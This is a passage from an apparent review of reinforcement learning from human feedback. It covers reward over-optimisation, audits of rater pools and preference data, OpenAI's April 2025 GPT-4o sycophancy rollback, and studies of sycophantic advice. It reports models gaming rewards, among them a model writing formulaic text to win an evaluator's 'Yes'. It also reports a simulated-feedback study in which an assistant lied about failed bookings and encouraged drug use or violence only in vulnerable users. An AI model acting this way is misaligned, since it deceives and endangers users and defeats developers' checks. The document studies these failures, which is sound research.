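Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

greatest possible gain ≈ σ · √(2 · min{K, log M})

Here K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons and σ is the standard deviation of the true score. The full formula also allows for the share of compared responses that are relevant to a new prompt. The logarithm comes from a limit on information. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the developer knows nothing about any others. At most, the comparisons reveal the best of those 2M responses, and the highest of n draws from a normal distribution rises only as the square root of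 log n.

The returns therefore diminish quickly. Even if every compared response were relevant to every prompt, 3,000 comparisons could support a gain of at most about 4.2 standard deviations, and 300,000 at most about 5.2. A hundred times as much data would raise the ceiling by less than a quarter. The formula also suggests that optimisation should go further as the data grows, with K rising in step with log M, because stopping sooner wastes data and going further risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

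Aouad and colleagues tested the rule using a reward model with 70 billion parameters as a stand-in for the true goal. They used it to label the better response in each of 300,000 pairs, which covered 1,000 prompts, and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. Their formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, including in tests with noise added to the labels. Again, no people took part. The theory also assumes that true scores follow a normal distribution. Its formula levels off where Gao and colleagues saw a decline, because it describes the best achievable result, not what careless training would produce.

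Over-optimisation can also occur when another model gives the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model was trained on reasoning problems, with rewards based on an evaluator's yes-or-no answers to questions about its solutions. Accuracy improved strongly at first, but much later in training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic text that drew a "Yes" from the evaluator whether or not they were right. Training stayed stable when the evaluator could consult a correct answer for just 1% of the prompts. This result is encouraging for problems with known answers, but less helpful where no answer key exists.

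### Training on users' thumbs

Contractors judge responses to other people's prompts, so a model in training usually has no information about who will rate it, but users rate replies to their own messages, which may reveal a great deal about them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns from user ratings. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model that Meta had already trained for safety, and repeatedly tuned it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

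In one setting, a user asked the assistant to book a flight, and the booking tool returned an error the user could not see. Users tended to rate the assistant lower if it mentioned the error. After training, it often claimed the booking had succeeded or cast doubt on the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

In another setting, users talk to the assistant as they would to a therapist, and some want encouragement to take drugs or commit violence. Williams and colleagues first assumed that every user would reward such encouragement, which they admit is unrealistic. They then made only 2% of users susceptible and gave them background details suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The other 98% rewarded sound advice. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and advised the rest appropriately.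 An average over all users would have hidden nearly all of the harm. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity also did not detect it, and in the 2% version the model scored no worse than before training.

Two remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples, even as three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the assistant from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the assistant instead learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect.

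The experiment used simulated users with the weakness under study built in. It shows that a model can learn to find and exploit a rare vulnerability when the conversation reveals it, but not how common such users are or how real ones would respond. Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters if even a small minority of users are vulnerable in this way. They also found the same kind of exploitation after training Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Carroll worked on both this study and the audit of Wen and colleagues' experiment. The auditors accept that optimising for users' approval has misled people in deployed products. Their doubts are about ordinary training on the judgments of paid raters.

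### Helping raters find errors

These experiments could suggest that ratings become less trustworthy as models improve, if raters work alone. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, however, some contractors saw up to eight criticisms of each summary, written by a language model, which they could adopt or edit. These contractors found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without help, and took about the same time apart from the extra writing.

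Raters might have accepted bad criticisms because the model offered them, so the people who had planted the flaws checked the criticisms. They judged 71% valid when raters had help and 73% when raters had none. For ordinary summaries written by a model, help raised the share in which raters found something to criticise from 54% to 78% and lowered their average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

Critiques help because checking a stated flaw is easier than finding one. In the flooded cellar example, a rater who would never have read the policy could confirm a criticism that cited its clause on groundwater. But someone would have to give the critic the policy first, or its criticisms would be guesses, as the raters' judgments were.

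Debate extends the idea by having two models argue for different answers while a person judges between them. Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debating with more persuasive language models leads to more truthful answers. The persuasiveness that misled judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment may be less dangerous when an equally able opponent can expose a false claim. However, Wen and colleagues point out that most trials of help for raters have not used subtle, misleading errors, and name Saunders and colleagues' work as an exception.

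Even with help, those contractors missed more than half of the planted flaws. Larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise. Their ability to criticise improved faster on summaries, but the pattern was less clear on artificial tasks such as addition and logic puzzles. The models also seemed to recognise some flawed answers without being able to explain what was wrong, and this gap did not clearly narrow as they grew. Saunders and colleagues had first tried helping people compare two answers, which is what raters in RLHF usually do, but found that task harder to work with and switched to a search for flaws. They did not train a model on the assisted judgments, so the trial does not show whether better criticism by raters produces a more accurate model.

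## Audits of rater pools and preference data

In the experiments on spotting errors, researchers recruited their own raters. Audits examine the raters developers hire and the comparisons those raters have already made. Auditors need to separate noise from bias, because collecting more comparisons averages out noise but not bias.

Suppose a fifth of a rater pool clicks at random, and 73% of the remaining, careful raters prefer the soothing answer about the flooded cellar. This noise lowers the soothing answer's share to 68% and its lead in reward from about 1 to 0.8, but it still wins. Now suppose that, for another pair of answers, only 45% of careful raters prefer the soothing one, but a fifth of the pool always picks it because it is quicker to read. This bias raises its share to 56%, so the wrong answer wins, and even a million more comparisons from the same pool would not correct the result.

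### The first pools

The best public descriptions of rater pools are from 2022 and are now outdated. Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, 19 of whom answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of respondents, or four people, and Americans made up 17%. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree.

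Raters who had produced no training data agreed with one another 77% of the time, slightly more often than those who had (73%). Reward models trained on some of the contractors' choices predicted other contractors' choices with 69.6% accuracy, almost as high as the 72.4% for the contractors they were trained on. The pool therefore had fairly uniform tastes, which is unsurprising, since OpenAI had used agreement with its own researchers to select it.

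Anthropic drew its early raters from crowd workers in the United States. Casper and colleagues report that 68% of them were white. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that the company's researchers and its crowd workers agreed only about 63% of the time. This figure compares raters with staff, so it isn't strictly comparable with the other company's, which compares raters with each other. Anthropic let the workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, so some of the disagreement may reflect different readings of the words.

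Agreement between raters is a poor measure of quality on its own. A developer can raise it by removing raters who disagree with the majority, and raters who share a misconception can agree on the wrong answer.

### Who rates in 2025 and 2026

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) lists raters' demographics and working conditions among the data that remain proprietary. Most of what outsiders know about current rater pools comes from leaked documents, lawsuits and interviews.

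The most detailed account is *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media investigation of OpenAI, which reported that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. According to IBTimes Australia's summary, *Inside Project Lily*, the contractors first write down what the user was trying to do, then critique several versions of the reply and score each from one to seven. They also see a summary of the user's past interactions with ChatGPT, so they have more context than InstructGPT's raters had.

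Under the instructions, replies should be less sycophantic and more restrained, with fewer emojis. In Coyne's terms, these raters extend the designers' judgment, and OpenAI is using them to correct sycophancy, which users' approval is thought to encourage. A finding that raters rewarded flattery in 2022 may therefore not apply to this group. The instructions are not evidence that the raters follow them, or that ChatGPT has become less sycophantic as a result.

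The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT* reports, citing the 404 Media investigation, that the company Mercor organises the contractors' review of ChatGPT conversations. One reviewer in North America said the work paid more than $50 an hour. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that people also review conversations to improve its models, but only those of users who have opted in. When 404 Media asked OpenAI whether it had ever explicitly told users that contractors might read their prompts, the company did not answer directly. It later pointed to a page saying that humans may review content to "improve model performance".

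Google also uses outside firms. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes a Guardian report that thousands of people check its chatbots' answers on subjects from medicine to astrophysics. According to Slashdot's summary of a WIRED investigation, one of those firms, GlobalLogic, seemed to be using its raters to train a system that would replace them by rating responses automatically. If that succeeds, the system will continue to apply the raters' biases after they have left.

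One vendor can supply several rival developers. Scale AI's customers included Google, Meta and OpenAI until Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in it. As a result, OpenAI was winding down its work with Scale and Google was reportedly planning to leave, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025). A shared vendor could give competing models the same bias, and a change of vendor can change who rates a model without users knowing.

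Recruitment has shifted towards people with credentials. Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) describes the platform Outlier trying to recruit journalists, and Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes a Canadian graduate who searched for media work for months before xAI hired her to train its chatbot, Grok. Mercor claims to accept 1% to 2% of applicants. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports that an AI avatar interviews applicants to such platforms by video and assesses their pacing and enunciation as well as their answers. Lawyers and doctors can check claims that general crowd workers can't, so ratings from these pools may be better evidence about facts. But these pools are no more representative of the public than general crowds are, and screening applicants on how they speak could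 make them less so.

### Datasets built to record disagreement

Academic and corporate researchers have collected ratings from much broader groups. For *The PRISM Alignment Project*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples chosen to match the census in Britain and the United States. Participants described their backgrounds and values in a survey, then held conversations with 21 language models. In the opening turn they usually saw replies from several models and scored each from 1 to 100, which records how strongly they preferred one reply to another as well as the order. The data contain 8,011 conversations, each linked to the participant's survey answers.

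Participants chose the topic of some conversations, while others had to concern values or a controversial subject. People from different backgrounds raised different topics and ranked the models differently. Kirk and colleagues also simulated choosing one model for everyone using a sample's scores, and found that the make-up of the sample affected how well the choice served the wider population. The simulation only tested selection among finished models, as they did not train a model on each sample. The study probably overstates disagreement about everyday requests because its design favoured contentious subjects.

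*Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) addresses the effect on training more directly. It reports a survey of 15,000 people in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Their preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 leading language models. If the insurer's developer samples two answers about the cellar and both are soothing, even a perfectly representative crowd can't show that many people wanted an exact answer.

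Zhang and colleagues showed that the usual way of collecting comparisons fails to teach models the range of people's preferences, even on two well-known dimensions on which countries' values differ. Prompting the model to produce deliberately different responses made training methods considerably better at learning those preferences. They used this technique to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons from raters in five countries.

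Broader recruitment can change a trained model, but only if raters are given different responses to choose between and training preserves the differences in their preferences. A single reward pools those preferences into one ranking, as the voting proofs describe, so a developer could recruit raters in 75 countries and still release a model that gives everyone the same answer.

### What the preference data reward

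Two audits examined Anthropic's public comparisons of model responses, which many researchers have used to train reward models. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare the responses in about 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of the data on 23 features, such as truthfulness, an authoritative tone and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature raised a response's chance of being preferred, holding the other features constant.

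Matching the user's views was among the strongest predictors of which response raters chose, though any one feature moved the probability of a response being chosen only a few percentage points from 50%. Truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen. With all 23 features, the model correctly predicted about 71% of choices in pairs it had not seen, roughly as well as a large reward model trained on the same data.

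A consistent preference for agreement is a systematic bias rather than random noise, and Shapira and colleagues derive growing sycophancy from this kind of bias. But we can't tell from a correlation why the raters chose as they did. They may have preferred responses that matched the user's beliefs because those beliefs were true. Controlling for truthfulness may not have fully ruled out this explanation, because GPT-4's judgments of truthfulness were imperfect.

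*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a reward model learns raters' preferences. It compared two versions of a small public reward model on all 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's comparison dataset. The first version had trained only on other datasets, and the second had trained on Anthropic's as well. The first scored the response raters preferred higher in 57% of pairs, and the second did so in 74%. The second therefore scored the rejected response higher in 26% of pairs, even though it had trained on this dataset. (The abstract applies the 26% figure to pairs where another language model disagreed with the raters, but the results section calculates it over the whole dataset.) In 8% of pairs, the first version scored the preferred response higher but the second did not.

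Much of this could be noise. If any two people agreed 63% of the time, as Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers did, and every pair of responses split opinion to the same degree, that split would be about 75 to 25. A reward model that always favoured the majority's choice would contradict about a quarter of individual choices, close to what Revel and colleagues found. The dataset records only one choice per pair, so nobody can check which choices a majority would have shared.

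Their other results fit this explanation. GPT-4 Turbo, which they used to label the texts, found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of pairs, and the researchers also often found the two texts indistinguishable when they read them. Where GPT-4 Turbo's labels did show a difference, they matched the rater's choice in 86% of the pairs that both reward models had ranked as the rater did, but in only 34% of those that both had ranked the other way. Raters may have erred in the second group, or the language models may share a preference that people don't have. Revel and colleagues favour the view that confusion in the data is a significant cause, but acknowledge that labels from different language models may not agree.

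They also found some bias in the reward model. They had another language model reword a random 1% of the pairs, changing the style but not the meaning, and the reward model's agreement with raters fell from 74% to 71%. Of the style features they tested, only changes in how positive a text sounded had a statistically significant effect, raising by 12% or 13% the odds that the reward model would stop matching the rater's choice. But training on the comparisons had also made the model reward harmlessness much more and eloquence less, as its developers would have wanted.

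Neither analysis can predict how a tuned model will behave, because that depends partly on the base model and the optimisation pressure, as Shapira and colleagues' formula shows. The audited pairs also come from older models, whose responses may differ from those the reward model will score during training. When Sharma and colleagues optimised responses against an Anthropic reward model, some forms of sycophancy increased while others decreased. To find out how a bias in the comparisons affects a model, a developer has to train with and without it and measure the difference.

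### Pay, time and instructions

Bianet's account suggests how working conditions could bias even well-qualified raters. A communications expert it calls Victoria worked for a leading AI laboratory through a talent platform. Soon after she began, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she was not paid for tasks that ran over. The workforce tripled and tasks disappeared within seconds, so her paid work fell from twenty hours a week to three hours over her last two weeks.

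If raters must finish within a time limit to be paid, one who stops to look up whether groundwater counts as flooding may lose the fee, while one who judges by tone gets paid. Slow, careful raters also have the most reason to quit. Both effects would push ratings towards whatever a reader notices first, and hiring more raters under the same time limit would not remove this bias.

Victoria also describes guidelines that kept changing and team leaders who rarely answered questions. A reward model trained on several months of such comparisons would combine different standards without information about which applied to which pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues analyse this problem of hidden context. Victoria's colleagues feared that one badly rated task would end their contracts. That fear gives raters a reason to guess what a reviewer expects instead of reporting their own view, which raises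 agreement without making the ratings more accurate.

The evidence for these working conditions comes largely from anonymous accounts, and workers with grievances are probably more willing to talk to reporters. The accounts have some documentary support. According to Bianet, Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time and psychological harm from disturbing material. But a settlement doesn't establish that the claims were true, and none of this evidence measures how the conditions affected ratings. A developer could measure that cheaply by giving the same pairs of outputs to raters with different time limits and pay.

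### Raters who use AI

In September 2026, several outlets reported that contractors training OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. The original report, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026, for 404 Media), draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which have more than 10,000 workers. All three said that the rules forbid reviewers to use AI, and two knew of people removed for it. One contractor admitted using AI and supplied what they presented as a termination letter. Mercor, which had hired two of the three, told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for the work.

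One contractor said "tons" of people had been caught using AI in a group of thousands, which does not give a rate. Equity Mates' *The people paid to train AI are outsourcing their work to AI* repeats a 2023 estimate that AI had done 33% to 46% of the crowd work in one study, but that study involved different workers and a different task. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* relays New Scientist interviews in which a worker called "Alice" says the practice is widespread and only the careless get caught. Another, "Carol", began by asking a chatbot to check her work against the guidelines because she was afraid of losing her income.

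The people who check this work for AI use look for repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and suspiciously fast completion. The instructions that Cox obtained forbid them to use AI detectors, on the grounds that the detectors are unreliable. Wording and punctuation can reveal that a chatbot wrote a critique, but not that it chose a score from one to seven. A rater who asks a chatbot which reply is better and then waits a few minutes before clicking would be very hard to catch.

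Press coverage has concentrated on model collapse, the deterioration of models that train on text written by other models. HuffPost Greece quotes Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham, who thinks collapse is unlikely in practice because even 10% human data prevents it. Preference comparisons face a different danger, because raters who consult the same chatbot all vote for the answers it picks. If a fifth of the pool does this, it can have the same effect as the fifth who always picked the soothing answer. These raters would also agree with one another unusually often, so a developer who judged raters by agreement might promote them.

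A fourth contractor, who has worked on models for various companies, told Cox that they either choose at random or deliberately pick the worst response. A few raters who deliberately pick the worst response do less harm than a few who use a chatbot. Someone who always reverses their honest choice cancels out one honest rater, so on average the two have the same effect as two people clicking at random. Saboteurs mostly add noise unless they are numerous or share a target.

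### Raters under strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit for a bias that would vary with a rater's state of mind. They hypothesise that people who spend long periods reading about abuse, grief or suicide, with little support, come to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional validation. Unlike the stable differences in background that PRISM records, this bias would lead the same person to judge differently on another day.

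In their illustration, a small shift in ratings produces a larger shift in the model's replies. If raters make a fifth of their judgments under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating reply, an even split becomes 53 to 47. This adds about 0.12 to the gap in reward. At β = 5, a model that was equally likely to give either reply would then give the validating one about 65% of the time.

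Shared conditions make the problem harder to detect. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the judgments within each group are slightly correlated (0.1, where 1 means identical), they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Hiring more raters would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the three-point shift.

The proposal has not been tested on real ratings. Its numbers are invented for illustration, and the evidence that rating work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation, not from comparing chatbot replies. The planned pilot would give 200 prompts, a quarter of them about trauma and a quarter about loneliness, to three successive versions of the open model Tülu 3. It would check whether the proposed measures of validating language are reliable and whether they vary with the type of prompt. The pilot could not show that strained raters caused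 warm replies, because a company may have wanted a warm model. In addition, GPT-4o, not people, supplied preference ratings for Tülu's training.

A direct test of whether distressing material biases raters would compare each rater's choices before and after exposure, using records that only developers and their vendors hold. The usual check on a reward model instead measures how well it predicts comparisons kept out of training, so a biased model would pass if the same strained raters made those comparisons too.

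## Models in use: conflicts with users' interests and organisations' rules

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A finished product, like a reward model, can pass a test that shares its bias. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and three days later began to withdraw it because the model had become too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI published two accounts. In the shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training, the tests and the decision to launch.

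OpenAI trains such updates on several reward signals at once, which measure whether answers are correct, safe, consistent with its published rules and liked by users. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including changes to how the model used memory, fresher data and user feedback. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the ratings probably made the shift towards sycophancy larger. It did not disclose how it weighted the signals.

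An example with invented numbers shows how an added signal can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a reply that corrects the user 0.5 points above one that agrees, while the thumbs signal scores the agreeing reply 1.5 points higher. With the primary signal alone, at β = 5, a model that starts out equally likely to give either reply ends up agreeing about 8% of the time. If the thumbs signal gets 30% of the weight, the agreeing reply leads by 0.1 points, and the model agrees about 62% of the time.

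Before OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update, the company's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk that GPT-4o would be sycophantic for a while, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. The company released the update despite the testers' doubts because the A/B test users had responded well.

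Those A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. OpenAI had therefore trained the updated model on one of the measures it then used to evaluate it. A model tuned to earn more thumbs-up ratings tends to do well on such a test whether or not it has become more useful. The expert testers provided a more independent check because they judged the model against OpenAI's written principles, but they had only an impression to offer, with no figures to support it.

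By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In its first post, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let them choose between several default personalities. It later committed to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, add tests of sycophancy to its launch process and give hand testing more weight. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers and promised to announce small updates as well as large ones.

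OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so the update departed from the company's own stated goal. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode describes a model that endorsed harmful ideas, which suggests that the fault was more serious than an irritating tone.

The case is weaker evidence about the cause. The behaviour appeared with the update, and OpenAI reported more balanced responses after restoring the old version, so something in the update was very likely responsible. But the rollback reversed every change at once. To find out what the thumbs data contributed, OpenAI would have to train one version with every change except the thumbs data and another with only the thumbs data, then compare them. Neither post reports such a comparison, and the second calls its explanation an "early assessment" in which each change "may have played a part". Outsiders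 also cannot check the account, although OpenAI had little reason to invent the admission that it overrode its own testers. The explanation is consistent with the formula for how tuning amplifies agreement and with Williams and colleagues' experiment with simulated users, but that doesn't establish how much of the change came from the thumbs data.

### Sycophancy in a 2026 model

Sycophancy persisted in OpenAI's models after these reforms. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, one of the company's smaller models, under four conditions. In three, the model was told to put accuracy before agreement, to be mildly sycophantic, or to be strongly sycophantic. In the fourth, it received no added instructions, to show its default behaviour.

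By default, the model agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on a survey of opinions about language-processing research. The instruction to put accuracy first lowered this to 54.8%, and the strongly sycophantic one raised it to 89.5%. These are matters of opinion, so agreement isn't always a fault. The second test, in which a simulated user repeatedly disputed the model's answers to factual questions, is more telling. Accuracy was 59.6% by default, 81.9% with the instruction to put accuracy first and 8.7% with the strongly sycophantic one. The default model therefore gave up many correct answers it could have defended.

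Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions, and had another 198 get feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the default. Neither sycophantic version earned significantly higher ratings than the default. Developers who follow such ratings would have a reason to avoid the accuracy-first version, but not to make the default more flattering.

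The ratings did not correspond to any clear benefit or harm in the tasks. Neither the quality of the final emails nor how often people changed their opinions differed significantly between the versions. But each study had only about 50 people per version, so it could easily have missed modest differences. The results also come from one small model, and they don't show why it agrees so readily by default, because the researchers changed its instructions and not its training.

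### Advice that takes the user's side

Users can usually tell when a model has written them a bad email, but someone who asks whether they treated a friend badly can't check the answer in the same way, and may be asking because they want an outside view. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied what happens when a model answers such questions by taking the user's side.

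The researchers first gave 11,587 prompts to 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. About 2,000 of the prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. They also endorsed the user's action in 47% of cases that involved deception, illegality or other harm.

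On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher. (The paper's headline figure, that models affirm users "49% more often" than humans, also appears to be a difference in percentage points, because the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined.) These rates leave out replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the user's action. For ordinary advice, the median model gave only 885 clear replies to 3,027 questions.

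Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States tested the effects of endorsing replies. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts taken from the Reddit forum and read a single reply that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a model for eight turns. The researchers instructed the model either to endorse the participant's actions or not to, and the endorsing version did so about as often as leading commercial models. Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been, how willing they were to repair the relationship and how good the replies were. The table gives the estimated effect of the endorsing replies, in points on seven-point scales.

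| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair | Rated quality of reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

Repairing the relationship meant apologising, doing something to improve the situation or changing one's behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsing ones. Neither a warmer style nor the belief that a human had written the reply changed the effect on participants' judgment. In the live conversations, participants trusted the endorsing model more and were 13% more willing to use it again.

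### Why approval and interest come apart

The replies that participants rated highest also left them most sure of themselves in conflicts where most outsiders thought they were wrong. If a developer had used these ratings as comparisons to train a reward model, the model would have learned to prefer the endorsing reply. This could happen even with careful, honest raters, because the reply had influenced the judgment they used to evaluate it.

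A comforting reply serves users well if they asked for comfort and know that they are getting it. But Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described the endorsing models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They approved of the reply partly because they mistook a repetition of their own view for an independent opinion. Similarly, the policyholder in the flooded cellar example likes the soothing answer only as long as she believes it is true.

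The other person in the conflict may also lose out, by not getting an apology that the user would otherwise have offered. Replies from the endorsing model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain the effect. This is a two-person example of the kind of externality that Korinek and Balwit describe.

The live conversations are closer to ordinary use, but the participants' interests are harder to determine in them. Nobody independent had judged these real conflicts, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The imagined conflicts had been judged independently, though only by users of one Reddit forum, and participants had nothing at stake in them. All the experiments measured intentions or letters straight after the conversation, and none checked later whether people had reconciled.

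A bigger difficulty is that the experiments compared a model that endorsed the user's actions with one that disapproved of them. If disapproval made participants less sure of themselves, the two groups would differ even if endorsement had no effect. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a neutral group, and explain that people often read supposedly neutral replies as approval.

### Later studies and the missing replication

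No independent group appears to have repeated the experiments. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint reported two of the three, with 1,604 people, and the published version added the one that labelled replies as human or AI. Its result agrees with the others and partly replicates them, though it came from the same team and used the same imagined conflicts.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later work. It shares several researchers with the original and includes a neutral model. GPT-4o wrote the neutral replies, and a second pass removed any remaining validating language. In one study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. The study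 did not measure willingness to apologise, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result, but it suggests that part of the original gap may have come from the disapproving model.

Their main study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with an AI model discussed personal problems with it in twelve sessions, on topics the researchers chose because the user's plan was questionable. At the end, people with the sycophantic model were less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They were also closer to treating the model and their friends or family as equal sources of advice. They did not spend less time with others, and the study found no significant difference in intellectual humility. The effects are small, and the measure of social satisfaction was exploratory, but a product with hundreds of millions of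 users could spread them widely.

Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled models, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and choose which to continue with. The sycophantic model was chosen by 54.6%. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Letting users choose a personality, as OpenAI has promised, would therefore not necessarily reduce sycophancy, since many people would choose a sycophantic one.

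Another possible remedy is to warn users, which might correct their mistaken belief that the model is objective. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings on 2,610 people who discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic model. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A banner warning that the model might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered their trust in it and made it seem less objective, but did not significantly change how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict.

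The result is less conclusive than the paper's title suggests. Before the experiment, the researchers had decided to treat an effect as negligible only if they could rule out a benefit of 0.15 standard deviations. For the banner about agreement, the data are consistent with a benefit of up to 0.19 for belief in being right and 0.17 for willingness to repair, so a small benefit is still possible. But a warning that lowers trust much more reliably than it lowers influence would distort feedback in a new way, because users' ratings might fall while the advice influenced them about as much as before.

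### What general preference training changed

All of these experiments on advice changed a model's instructions, so they cannot show what preference training does. Showing that requires comparing the same model at different stages of training. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) did this in *More RLHF, More Trust?* with four models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, which were small for the time. They used about 100,000 of Anthropic's public comparisons of responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. They first trained each model to imitate the responses that raters had preferred. They then used the comparisons to train it further in two ways, either by reinforcement learning against a reward model or by direct tuning.

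| Criterion | Test | Change over the whole training | Where most of the change arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising wrongdoing | 983 descriptions of immoral acts | Share missed fell from 57% to about 39% | Both stages |
| Stereotypes | 1,152 stereotyped statements | Agreement rose from under 40% to over 80% | Imitation |
| Truthfulness | 817 multiple-choice questions | Accuracy fell by about a quarter | Imitation |
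| Privacy | 1,800 requests for details the user had asked the model to keep private | Leaks rose by about 12% | Comparisons |
| Toxicity | Unfinished sentences likely to provoke toxic text | No clear change | The stages roughly cancelled out |

General approval was evidently a poor guide to several things that a developer or deploying organisation might want. Only the models' ability to recognise wrongdoing clearly improved. Li and colleagues suggest that the models agreed with more stereotypes because they had learned to go along with users in general.

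That explanation may also undermine the one good result. Each question in the wrongdoing test was whether an act was against human morality, and the right answer was always yes. Each question in the stereotype test was whether the model agreed with a statement, and yes was always the biased answer. A model that had only learned to say yes more often would therefore look both more moral and more prejudiced. Including innocent acts in the wrongdoing test would help distinguish moral judgment from a habit of agreeing.

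Most of the loss of truthfulness and most of the rise in stereotyping came before any reward or comparison entered the training, so optimisation against an imperfect reward cannot explain them. The preference data may still have been responsible, because the model was trained to imitate replies that raters had preferred. The rise in privacy leaks came mainly during training on comparisons, so it is easier to attribute to that stage. A natural explanation is that raters usually prefer a reply that gives users what they ask for.

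The data may explain why the stages had opposite effects on toxicity. An automatic detector rated 5.7% of the preferred replies and 8.6% of the rejected ones as highly toxic. Imitating the preferred replies taught the models some toxic language, and learning from the comparisons then taught them to favour less toxic replies.

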